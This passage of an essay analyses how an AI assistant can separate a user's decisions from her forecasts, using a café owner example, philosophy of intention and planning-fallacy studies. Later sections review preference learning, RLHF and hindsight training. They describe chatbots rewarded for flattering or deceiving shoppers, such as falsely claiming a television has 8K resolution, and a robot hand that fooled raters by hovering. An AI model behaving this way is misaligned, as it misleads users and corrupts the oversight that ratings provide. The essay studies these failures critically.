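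Disagreement within a community is less of a problem for an assistant with one user. If the café owner says running a café will be good for her, the assistant can ask whether she means she'll enjoy her days more or be prouder of her life. It can then look for evidence about whichever she means. An assistant that had to infer both her beliefs and her values from her behaviour would have a harder task.

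But value judgements recur in the assistant's work too, and it can't ask the café owner about all of them. Alexandrova recommends that scientists identify the value judgements in their methods, check whether disagreements about them would affect the results, and consult the relevant people. An assistant can use the second step to decide when to ask. What the café owner means by "safe" doesn't matter if the police have closed the only road home, but it does if the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, because she might or might not accept that risk.

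In that case, the assistant could tell her that the road is icier than she thinks, give her the estimate and ask whether she still wants to drive. If she says yes, it should cancel the room. If she doesn't reply, it should keep the booking, because paying for an unused room is much less bad than having nowhere to stay on a freezing night.

Sometimes the assistant won't be able to find a forecast in what she says. Suppose the café has opened and had a poor autumn, and she says it would be cruel to let her barista go before Christmas. The assistant could ask her what would make it cruel, but it shouldn't treat "cruel" as an amount of suffering to estimate. If she says he won't find other work until spring, she has made a forecast, and the assistant can check local vacancies. If she says he gave up a secure job to help her open, looking up vacancies won't answer her concern, so the assistant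 should keep him on the December rota and show her what his wages will do to the café's cash flow.

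## Whether "I will" states a decision or a forecast

A plan combines a decision with a forecast, much as a mixed claim such as "it's safe" combines a forecast with a value judgement. Suppose the café owner says on Monday, "I'll finish the accounts by Friday," and asks her assistant to book a meeting with the bank for Friday afternoon. Doing the accounts this week is her decision, and the assistant should not dispute it. But she is also predicting that they will be done by Friday, and if she is wrong, she will have no finished accounts to show the bank manager.

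### Anscombe's two lists

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, thought that a philosophical account couldn't rest on the common feeling that we can simply tell a prediction from an announcement of what someone means to do. She used "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. On her view, an expression of intention differs from an estimate in the kind of justification the speaker would offer. If someone asks the café owner why she'll finish by Friday, she could give a reason for acting ("So the bank can extend my overdraft"), evidence ("Because last year's took me four days"), or both.

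Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man comes home with margarine, he made his mistake in the shop and can't fix it by changing his list, while the detective recorded the purchase wrongly and has to correct the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

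An assistant helping with the accounts needs both kinds of list. The café owner put the accounts on her to-do list for Friday. If she has fallen behind by Wednesday, the assistant shouldn't quietly move the entry to the following Tuesday, because the entry records her intention, not a forecast. It should revise its own estimate of when the accounts will be ready, because the bank appointment depends on when they are ready.

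Learning a fact can also end a person's intention, even if nobody has forecast what she will do. Anscombe held that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the second won't follow. If the café owner is working late so that the bank can decide before Christmas, but its lending committee doesn't meet until January, the assistant should tell her. She may still want to finish by Friday, but she'll need a different reason.

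### Does intending include expecting?

In "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971), the philosopher Paul Grice discusses a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His listener reasonably objects that he should have mentioned this at the start. Grice concludes that people who intend to do something normally believe they will do it.

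This raises a problem about where the belief comes from, since people don't usually decide to do something by gathering evidence that they will. Grice wrote that if deciding were enough to justify the belief, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). His solution was that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and premises about their abilities. This account suits an assistant, which can take the café owner's word that she is determined to finish and check whether anyone could reconcile eleven months of receipts in four evenings.

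David Velleman was more willing to let the belief come before the evidence. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he described an intention as an expectation that a person forms because they want it to come true, and that helps to make itself true. The café owner doesn't need sufficient evidence that she will finish before she makes up her mind. Once she has decided, she knows that she intends to finish, and if she usually carries out her intentions, she then has evidence that she will. Michael Bratman objected that if people are generally moved to fulfil their own expectations, someone who expects to trip over a step should have some motivation to trip.

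Bratman also described someone who intends to post his bills on the way to work but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. Some philosophers reply that he only intends to try. If Bratman is right, the café owner could accept her assistant's low estimate and doubt that the accounts will be ready, while still fully intending to finish them. Even on Velleman's account, her belief that she will finish is only as reliable as her record of doing what she intends.

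### Predicting a choice while making it

A more radical view is that a person can't sensibly predict her own choice while she is making it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defended this with an argument about betting. Suppose the café owner is deciding on Monday evening whether to start the accounts or see a film, and prefers the accounts. A friend offers to sell her a ticket that pays £10 if she starts them tonight. She can make the ticket pay by starting them, so she should be willing to give anything up to £10 for it. If the price she'd pay measures how likely she thinks the event is, she must be certain that she will start. But then seeing the film is no longer a real possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide.

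Levi concluded that people should not assign probabilities to their options while choosing between them. He said only that the probabilities couldn't help them choose, not that assigning them would be contradictory. He also accepted that people can predict their own actions when they aren't deliberating about them.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had replied that someone who doubts she will start the accounts, even after buying the ticket, would be foolish to pay nearly £10 for it. Levi answered that his own argument covers only options the agent controls, where choosing to do something guarantees that she does it. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* also rejects the thesis, using the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine.

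That answer leaves the Friday plan largely outside Levi's thesis. The café owner can choose to open the receipts folder tonight, but she can't settle tonight whether she will still be working through it on Thursday after a twelve-hour shift. The thesis also applies only to the person deciding, so it gives the assistant no reason to avoid a forecast.

### Trusting one's own resolve

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, extend the special treatment of one's own actions to long projects. They imagine someone who wants to run a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. She has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on each, but she can't treat the two uncertainties alike, because she doesn't control the lottery, while running is up to her. She can make her decision to run conditional on getting a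 place, but not on whether she will run.

Marušić and Schwenkler similarly distinguish an injured ankle on the morning of the race, which would give her a reason to stay at home, from wanting to stay in bed, which would not. She can therefore make her decision conditional on being fit, but she can't sensibly plan to run "unless I don't feel like it". If she reasoned about herself purely in probabilities, she would have to say, "I'll run, though there's a 20% chance I won't," which they consider incoherent.

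In an earlier book, *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić argued that a person can therefore rationally believe she will succeed at something difficult even when success is statistically unlikely, provided that it is up to her. She should still treat the statistics as evidence of how hard the task is, which may lead her to join a training group or choose an easier goal. Marušić and Schwenkler also concede that a 20% chance of failure stops her from *knowing* that she'll run, much as a person who often makes mistakes in long division may not know her answer even when it is right.

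Difficulty and probability are hard to keep apart in this way. Some gamblers ask casinos to bar them. If a gambler were confident he could stay away, the effort of doing so wouldn't justify such a drastic step. The obvious reason for taking it is that he thinks he would probably go back. The café owner is in a milder version of his position. To decide whether to meet the bank on Friday or the following week, she needs to know how likely she is to finish the accounts in time, not just that they will be tedious.

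### Whether an adviser may share the optimism

Marušić's argument depends on the action being up to the person who believes it will happen. Finishing the accounts isn't up to the assistant, so the argument gives the assistant no licence of its own. In *Believing in Others*, Paul and Morton consider whether friends and mentors might have such a licence for a different reason.

Paul and Morton start from the idea that the same evidence often permits more than one reasonable conclusion, because people can reasonably differ over how much evidence they need before changing their minds. Someone pursuing a hard goal does well to require more evidence before deciding that she is failing, since otherwise every setback would tempt her to quit. A friend may adopt the same standard on her behalf, but Paul and Morton conclude that friends aren't obliged to, because she also needs people around her who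 notice the warning signs and keep other opportunities open.

They make an exception for sincerity. Doubting that a friend will succeed doesn't normally wrong her, but doubting her commitment without good evidence may, because it treats her as a mechanism to diagnose instead of an agent who sets her own goals. They add that a history of abandoned resolutions generally shouldn't be enough to justify this doubt. The assistant can therefore tell the café owner that she has missed similar dates before, but it shouldn't tell her that she doesn't mean it this time.

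An assistant can't be as optimistic as a friend can, because it makes forecasts for so many people. If two café owners ask it about their chances of winning the same lease, it can't truthfully give each of them 70%. If it shared every user's confidence about meeting their deadlines, its forecasts would be badly calibrated overall.

### How often people finish when they say they will

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students who had nearly finished their honours theses to predict when they would hand them in. They also asked students about everyday projects. The days in the table are averages for only those people who had finished by the time the researchers stopped checking, so they understate the delays.

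| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | not asked |
| Academic project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 74% |
| Non-academic task, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 70% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 84% |

Even when the thesis students had to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, fewer than half finished by the date they gave. Their ordinary predictions were still quite informative, because students who named later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. The café owner would probably take longer over a job she expected to finish next month than over one she expected to finish on Friday, so an assistant should treat her "Friday" as evidence and adjust it.

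External deadlines were a better guide to when work would be finished than the students' own predictions. Among 62 students whose academic projects had external deadlines, the work was due in 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0, and about four in five met the deadline. To estimate when the accounts will be ready, the assistant should ask when the bank needs them.

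Buehler and colleagues had the students in the last row of the table think aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work and how it would go, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about possible obstacles. The students also attributed their own earlier delays to more temporary and specific causes than their friends' delays, which makes it easier to think that the next project will be different.

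In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which was about a day before. This hardly changed their predictions. Others also had to work out what date that pattern implied for the tutorial and describe how they might come to finish then. They predicted an average of 7.0 days, against 5.5 in the control group, and 60% finished by the date they predicted, against 29%. However, their errors were no smaller on average, because they were now too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic. If an assistant padded every user's estimate, it would likewise correct the overall optimism without showing which users would finish late.

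Observers are biased too. Buehler and colleagues asked other people to predict when the students would finish, and these observers relied more on past behaviour and predicted times that were too late. An assistant that learned only to distrust plans could make the same mistake. *Backward planning* tested another way to make people's own predictions more realistic. Participants who planned backwards from the finished task to the present predicted later completion times than those who planned forwards.

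### From intention to behaviour

The gap extends beyond timing. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions, for instance to exercise, and then measured what they did. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of people in the comparison groups, but outdid only about 64% of them in behaviour. Intentions do affect what people do, but when a user becomes much keener to do something, their likelihood of doing it rises less.

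In "Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions" (2006), Derek Koehler and Connie Poon argued that when people predict their own behavior, they give too much weight to how strongly they intend something now and too little to whatever will make it easier or harder to carry out, such as a reminder at the right moment. Whether the café owner's suppliers have sent their invoices is therefore a better guide for the assistant than her enthusiasm on Monday.

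Todd Rogers and Masa Aida compared people's predictions about whether they would vote with official turnout records. Their "Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote" (2014) used seven pre-election surveys with 29,403 respondents. Many people who said they would vote didn't, and in the surveys that Rogers and Aida first reported, between 29% and 56% of those who said they wouldn't vote did. Past voting predicted turnout better than stated intentions, even when the researchers relied on respondents' own memory of it. So the assistant may be able to improve on the café owner's forecast with just a list of the dates she named and the dates she finished.

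AI models that predict individuals have made progress on a different task. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than established cognitive models did. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

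Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) got weaker results with "digital twins", language models given extensive data about particular people. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own answers averaged only about 0.2. The extra personal data helped the twins rank people against one another but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer.

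None of these three projects asked people to forecast their own behaviour and then compared those forecasts with the model's. Park and colleagues came closest, but repeating a survey answer is much easier than finishing the accounts. The results suggest that a model can learn a lot about how people choose in general, but the voting records are better evidence about whether this user will finish this job on Friday, because they allow a direct comparison between self-prediction and an alternative.

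### Promises and earlier selves

Suppose the café owner has promised her accountant the figures by Friday, and he has kept Saturday free to check them. Her promise gives him a claim that only he can waive. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon attributes much of a promise's force to the assurance it provides. The accountant turned down other work because she told him he could count on her, so she owes him either the figures or a prompt warning.

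The odds then matter to the accountant as well. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić distinguishes promising to do something difficult from promising the impossible, which isn't up to us at all. A promise to finish by Friday can be sincere even if many people in her position would miss the date. But the accountant may need a figure he can plan around, so the assistant could suggest that she also promise to tell him by Wednesday noon if the work is slipping, since that is almost entirely within her control.

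Her promise to her partner to cap the loan works the same way. If she asks the assistant to prepare an application for a larger sum, it should remind her of the cap and ask whether her partner has agreed to raise it. The assistant isn't her partner's agent and has no right to cancel an application she is legally free to make, but it shouldn't help her hide the larger loan.

People also bind themselves. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let students on a course for professionals set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. Choosing the last day of term for all three would have left the students the most freedom, but most chose earlier dates. Students in another section, whose teacher had imposed evenly spaced deadlines, got higher marks. These results suggest that people know something about their own weaknesses but don't always bind themselves tightly enough.

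Suppose the café owner tells her assistant on Monday to block social media until the accounts are done, and on Wednesday she tells it to lift the block. She has the same authority to decide on both days. Marušić and Schwenkler's contrast between the ankle and the warm bed helps distinguish two possible reasons for the change. If a customer has posted that the café gave them food poisoning, the owner has a new reason to go online. If she is just bored with receipts, she is in the situation she set up the block for.

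But an assistant that weighed up her reasons each time would soon be supervising her. It would do better to ask on Monday how she wants to be able to undo the block, perhaps after a half-hour wait, and then keep to those terms. If she never set any, her latest instruction should stand, because an offhand request on Monday isn't a clear enough decision to surrender control on Wednesday. (Psychiatry has formal directives for people who expect to lose the capacity to decide.)

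### Whether hearing the odds weakens resolve

There is a serious argument for keeping quiet about the odds. Morton and Paul write in *Grit* that people often give up because they lose confidence that further effort will succeed. If Velleman is right that an intention is partly a self-fulfilling expectation, an assistant that lowers the expectation could make failure more likely.

A simple model shows how this would complicate the forecast. Suppose that if the café owner's confidence is c, her actual chance of finishing by Friday is

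0.2 + 0.4c

At 80% confidence, her chance is 52%. If the assistant tells her 52% and she believes it, her chance falls to about 41%. If it then corrects the forecast to 41%, her chance falls to about 36%. The only forecast that remains true after she believes it is 33%, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.33 is about 0.33. By giving her that forecast, an honest assistant would have lowered her chance from 52% to 33%. If her confidence had no effect on her work, the assistant could state her chance without changing it.

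The tutorial experiment offers some evidence on how large the effect is. The students who had linked the task to their past predicted later dates, but the three groups' actual completion times didn't differ significantly, at 6.8 days in the control group and 7.0 in the group with more realistic predictions. But Buehler and colleagues' students had made their own forecasts, and they had to finish a short task by a fixed date to get course credit. Nobody had told them that they would probably be late with something they cared about.

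In later experiments, Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Griffin (2010) found that leading people to predict an earlier finish made them start sooner. It also made them finish sooner if they could do the job in one sitting, but not if it took several sessions. The accounts will take several evenings, so hearing a realistic date will probably do the café owner little harm, provided she still starts tonight.

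If-then plans do more to help people act. They link a specific situation to a specific action, such as "If I've locked up on Tuesday, then I'll open the receipts folder before I go upstairs." Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. About three quarters of those who had first specified when and where they would write the report wrote it in time, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on achieving goals.

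Larger field experiments have been less encouraging. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees a reminder about free flu vaccinations. The vaccination rate among those also prompted to write down a date and time was 4.2 percentage points higher than the 33.1% in the control group. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks, and found no increase in attendance. Such plans may work better for a single task with a clear first step than for a habit.

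If-then plans can also narrow the gap between prediction and performance by improving performance. Sander Koole and Mascha van 't Spijker (2000) found that students who made such plans for a writing assignment became more optimistic about when they would finish, but they also finished sooner, by enough to reduce their overall bias. An assistant that helps the café owner make an if-then plan should therefore make its own forecast slightly more optimistic, rather than treat her new confidence as further evidence of the planning fallacy.

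### A reply to the Friday plan

Suppose the assistant has records of the café owner's last ten bookkeeping jobs. She finished four by the day she had named and nine within three working days of it. Missing supplier invoices caused most of the delays. The bank can see her on Friday or the following Wednesday, and her overdraft doesn't run out until the end of the month. The assistant could reply:

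"I've put the accounts down for Friday. Based on your last ten bookkeeping jobs, I think there's about a 40% chance you'll finish them by then and a 90% chance by next Wednesday. Late invoices have been the usual problem. Shall I book the bank for Wednesday and ask if they could see you sooner if you're ready? If you'd prefer Friday, I'll book that, and we can check on Thursday at noon whether to move it. It might also help to decide now that if any invoices are missing when you lock up tomorrow, you'll chase them before you go upstairs."

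The assistant leaves Friday on the to-do list, and its reply doesn't question whether she means it. The percentages come from only ten jobs, so the assistant should change them readily if she knows something that isn't in the records. If she answers that she has already done nine months of the accounts and has every invoice in a folder, Friday may be more likely than not. If she has no such news but still wants the Friday meeting, perhaps because a fixed appointment will make her get on with the work, the assistant should book it. The appointment may have that effect, given how closely Buehler and colleagues' students worked to their deadlines.

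## Whether a system can learn what people want without learning their mistakes

The café owner tells her assistant what she wants, but developers also train AI models on people's behaviour, such as what they buy or which of two answers they rate higher. Behaviour depends on what people expect as well as what they want, so a system that can't separate the two will treat mistaken forecasts as preferences.

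Suppose two patients refuse the same drug, whose side effects would be a burden of 10 to either of them. The first is very ill and values a cure at 80, but she thinks the drug has only a 10% chance of working. The second has mild symptoms and values a cure at 10, and he thinks the chance is 80%. They expect the same benefit:

0.1 × 80 = 0.8 × 10 = 8

That is less than 10, so both refuse. If trials show that the drug works for 80% of patients, telling the first patient raises her expected benefit to 64, which gives her good reason to take the drug. The second patient already believed the figure, so hearing it doesn't change the decision.

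### Identical choices, different reasons

Watching the patients for longer won't help if they only make choices of this kind. Both would still refuse a new version of the drug that reduced the burden to 9, and both would accept one that reduced it to 7.

A different choice could distinguish the two patients. Suppose a surgeon offers each of them an operation with the same cure and a burden of 20, and both believe the surgeon's estimate of a 50% chance of success. The operation's expected benefit is 40 to the first patient and 5 to the second, so only the first accepts. An observer can conclude that she values the cure more, if each patient values it equally whether it comes from a drug or an operation.

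In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage made a general version of that proviso part of his theory of choice. In his theory, a person chooses between acts, and each act leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if her choices follow certain rules, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility, with one set of probabilities for the states and one set of utilities for the outcomes. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this relies on state independence, meaning that how much she values an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world.

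Without state independence, an observer can treat a state as eight times as probable, divide the value of everything that happens in it by eight, adjust the probabilities and values of the other states to match, and predict exactly the same choices. The economist Robert Aumann gave Savage an example in a 1971 letter. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she is as likely to survive as to die. He would still rather win money if she survives than win it on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who assumed state independence would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to survive than to die.

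Benavoli and colleagues' robot learns a single value for each act from a person's choices, without assuming state independence or dividing that value into probabilities and utilities. In one of their examples, an employee of an online shop decides whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back first. The robot could learn that she tends to refund immediately, but not whether she does so because she thinks customers are honest or because she doesn't mind losing €10 to the occasional liar. If it then found that half the claims were false, it wouldn't know whether she would want to change her policy.

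### Any want can fit any behaviour

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could infer about someone's wants if it knew nothing about how she goes wrong. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. If π is what she would do in every situation, the system has to find a pair for which

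p(R) = π

They proved that every possible reward function fits the person's policy π, given some planner. The proof is short, because for any reward function one can choose a planner that produces π.

The first patient's refusal fits a woman who dislikes side effects and chooses sensibly. It also fits a woman who wants the drug but always does the opposite of what would get it, or one who wants nothing and refuses by reflex. More observation can't rule out these alternatives, because the proof assumes the system already has a complete description of what she would do.

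Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help with this problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each description. Someone who wants to be well and plans sensibly is about as simple to describe as someone who wants to be ill and plans against that goal, because the second description only adds minus signs to the first. A realistic description is probably longer than the absurd ones, since it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

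People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They called these normative assumptions and said a machine would need some too, because it can't learn them from observation alone.

Taking people's word about what they want is one such assumption. Speech is also behaviour, so the words "I want to get better" can't by themselves rule out that the speaker wants to be ill and always says the opposite of what they mean. But Davidson's argument about interpretation is a good reason for a machine to presume that people mostly mean what they say.

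### Assuming that the user knows what the machine knows

A more common assumption is that people choose well, apart from random slips, given the facts as the machine models them. The original assistance game makes this assumption because its human and robot share one model of the world. A machine that assumes this about real people can mistake their false beliefs for wants.

Suppose a machine correctly estimates that the drug works for 80% of patients and assumes that both patients know this. When a patient refuses the drug, the machine infers that 0.8 times the value of the cure is less than 10, so the cure is worth less than 12.5 to that patient. That is right for the second patient, who values it at 10, but badly wrong for the first, who values it at 80. If she refuses again next month, the machine becomes more confident in this wrong estimate. It may stop mentioning the drug to her. In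 the off-switch game, that kind of certainty removes a machine's reason to wait for a person's decision.

A machine can avoid this if it has other evidence of what the person wants. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) had people steer a simulated lunar lander. The machine knew where they were trying to land, so it could infer from their steering errors what they wrongly believed about the controls. It could then work out what they meant each movement to do, and do that instead. Likewise, a system that knew the first patient valued a cure at 80 could infer from her refusal that she thought the drug had less than a 12.5% chance of working. But this method only works if the machine already knows the person's goal in some situations.

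### How ratings carry forecasts

Chatbot developers learn what people want largely from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Some ratings are weak evidence of what people want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. People may have no real preference about a routine greeting and give it a score because the form requires one. Asking them to rate the same response twice could help identify these ratings.

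A different problem arises when people do care about a response but rate it before acting on it. They can only rate how useful they expect it to be, and the response itself may have shaped that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the foresight value of an interaction as the utility the user expects given her beliefs after the conversation. It contrasts this with the hindsight value, which uses the same preferences but takes its forecast from a model of the world that the conversation hasn't influenced.

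The café owner's figures show how much immediate ratings can differ from ratings made in hindsight. Suppose one assistant flatters her and leaves her believing she has an 80% chance of success. She decides to open, which she expects to be worth 68. Another assistant shows her the register, which leaves her believing the chance is 30%, and she decides to keep her job, which she rates at 0. If she rates the conversations immediately, the flattering one scores 68 and the honest one 0. But if 30% is right, opening is worth −12 on average, so the honest conversation is better in hindsight.

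Training on her immediate ratings would therefore reward an assistant for raising her hopes. Liang and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a separate AI model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the simulated outcome. The assistant can still influence her decision but not how it turns out in the simulation, so raising her hopes no longer earns a better rating by itself.

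Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant then gains nothing just by raising the user's expectations, but the errors can still lead to rewards for bad advice. If the simulator gave cafés a 60% chance of success, opening would seem to be worth 36, and a flattering assistant that persuaded the owner to open would score better than an honest one that didn't. Even an accurate simulator could reward exaggeration if it led a hesitant user to a good decision. Kazeev and Phan saw this danger in rewarding outcomes alone.

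RLHS therefore only partly answers the objection about shared beliefs. It replaces the user's forecast with the developer's simulator, so the developer has to know more than the user about how her decision will turn out.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that when an evaluator sees N steps into the future, the comparison of two assistants can be wrong by at most

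γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is 18 with no hindsight, about 2.2 after twenty steps and less than 0.1 after fifty. A simulation of the café's opening week would leave out most of what its owner cares about.

### The marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advised customers of an online shop. In each scenario, a customer considered three versions of a product, such as a television, and required a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each version's price and eight features, some of which the shop had left unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features, or in some scenarios the prices, and had to ask the chatbot about them.

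The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes, and compared pairs of shops to produce the training data, which included 10,000 comparisons for each task. Some chatbots were trained on comparisons the simulated customer made right after the conversation, and others on comparisons made with "partial hindsight", after the customer had found out whether the chosen product met the requirement.

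The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0. In one scenario, a $1,438 television and a $1,860 television had 8K resolution. The listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't specify its resolution. Buying the first scored 1, the second 0.77 and the third −1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

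The table gives average results for Llama-2-7B. PPO and DPO are common training methods. With PPO, the chatbot generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them, while with DPO it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Liang and colleagues rescaled the customers' satisfaction ratings from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
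| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost as satisfied as the scale allowed, but a true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. Hindsight training made using the chatbot slightly better than buying nothing, which would have scored 0. Even the less accurate simulation in the last row removed most of the harm.

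The effects went beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on questions about false or invented content rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training on the marketplace alone. After training on immediate feedback it was 0.43.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained in one of the two ways. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, or how often buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second, and true utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second.

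This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to distinguish honest from misleading advice. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because the researchers assigned each customer's requirement and revealed the outcome within minutes. The café owner's wants are less clear-cut, and she won't know her outcome for years.

Partial hindsight also leaves out what would have happened under the other options, which an evaluator would need to see. In one of the chatbot's failures, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have learned that its racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper machine had them too. The café owner has the same difficulty in real life, since she can see how her café does but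 not how another five years in the office would have gone.

### Hindsight from real life

Today's leading assistants are far more capable than the models Liang and colleagues trained, so the effects may not be the same size in them. A later study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined whether people's ratings change after real events. It used a browser extension that prompted people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then to rate it again after they opened an email on a similar subject. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

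Participants changed their trust ratings in 40 of the 71 conversations, lowering them in 32. One participant had confidently told her colleagues about a workplace policy because ChatGPT had described it, then learned that it no longer applied. Another rated a response more highly after reading several papers on the subject. Of the five kinds of rating compared, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence from so few people. A related email also doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. The study supports the idea that early ratings can be too generous, but it trained no model, so it doesn't show that later ratings would produce a better assistant.

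Luck also affects real outcomes. Some cafés with good odds will fail, and their owners may blame the advice even if the forecast was sound. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people judged the same decision worse when it happened to turn out badly. RLHS could reduce this problem by simulating each decision many times and averaging the ratings.

Developers can also learn from what users do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several behaviours at different times after a conversation, instead of one immediate reaction. If a chatbot learns to exploit one of these behaviours, its developers can identify which one and count it against the chatbot. But later behaviour still depends on what users believe, so a user who comes back every day may be getting good advice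 or may wrongly believe that she is.

Someone also has to decide how long to wait before measuring. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term benefit should state whose welfare they are measuring, over what period and by which values. The café owner's rating might reflect mostly exhaustion after one year and pride after ten. She could tell the assistant which rating matters more to her.

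### Working out what the rater believed

Another remedy keeps the original rating but interprets it differently. In an early RLHF experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from video, and some rewarded it for hovering between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgment of what the person thought had happened. If the system knows that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can learn that she values grasping.

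In their model, a person rates behaviour by adding up how much she values each feature, weighted by how far she believes it is present. Suppose the café owner rates two sets of her assistant's accounts. She gives 10 to the first, which she believes is tidy and fully reconciled with her receipts, and 2 to the second, which she believes is only tidy. Tidiness is therefore worth 2 to her and reconciliation 8. If the assistant in fact reconciled nothing in the first set, that set is worth only 2. A system that treated her 10 as the set's true value would learn to produce tidy accounts without checking any receipts.

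The calculation fails if her beliefs don't vary enough. If she assumes that all tidy accounts are reconciled and all untidy ones aren't, her scores will combine the two features, and a 10 could mean 8 for reconciliation and 2 for tidiness or the reverse. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the examples she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

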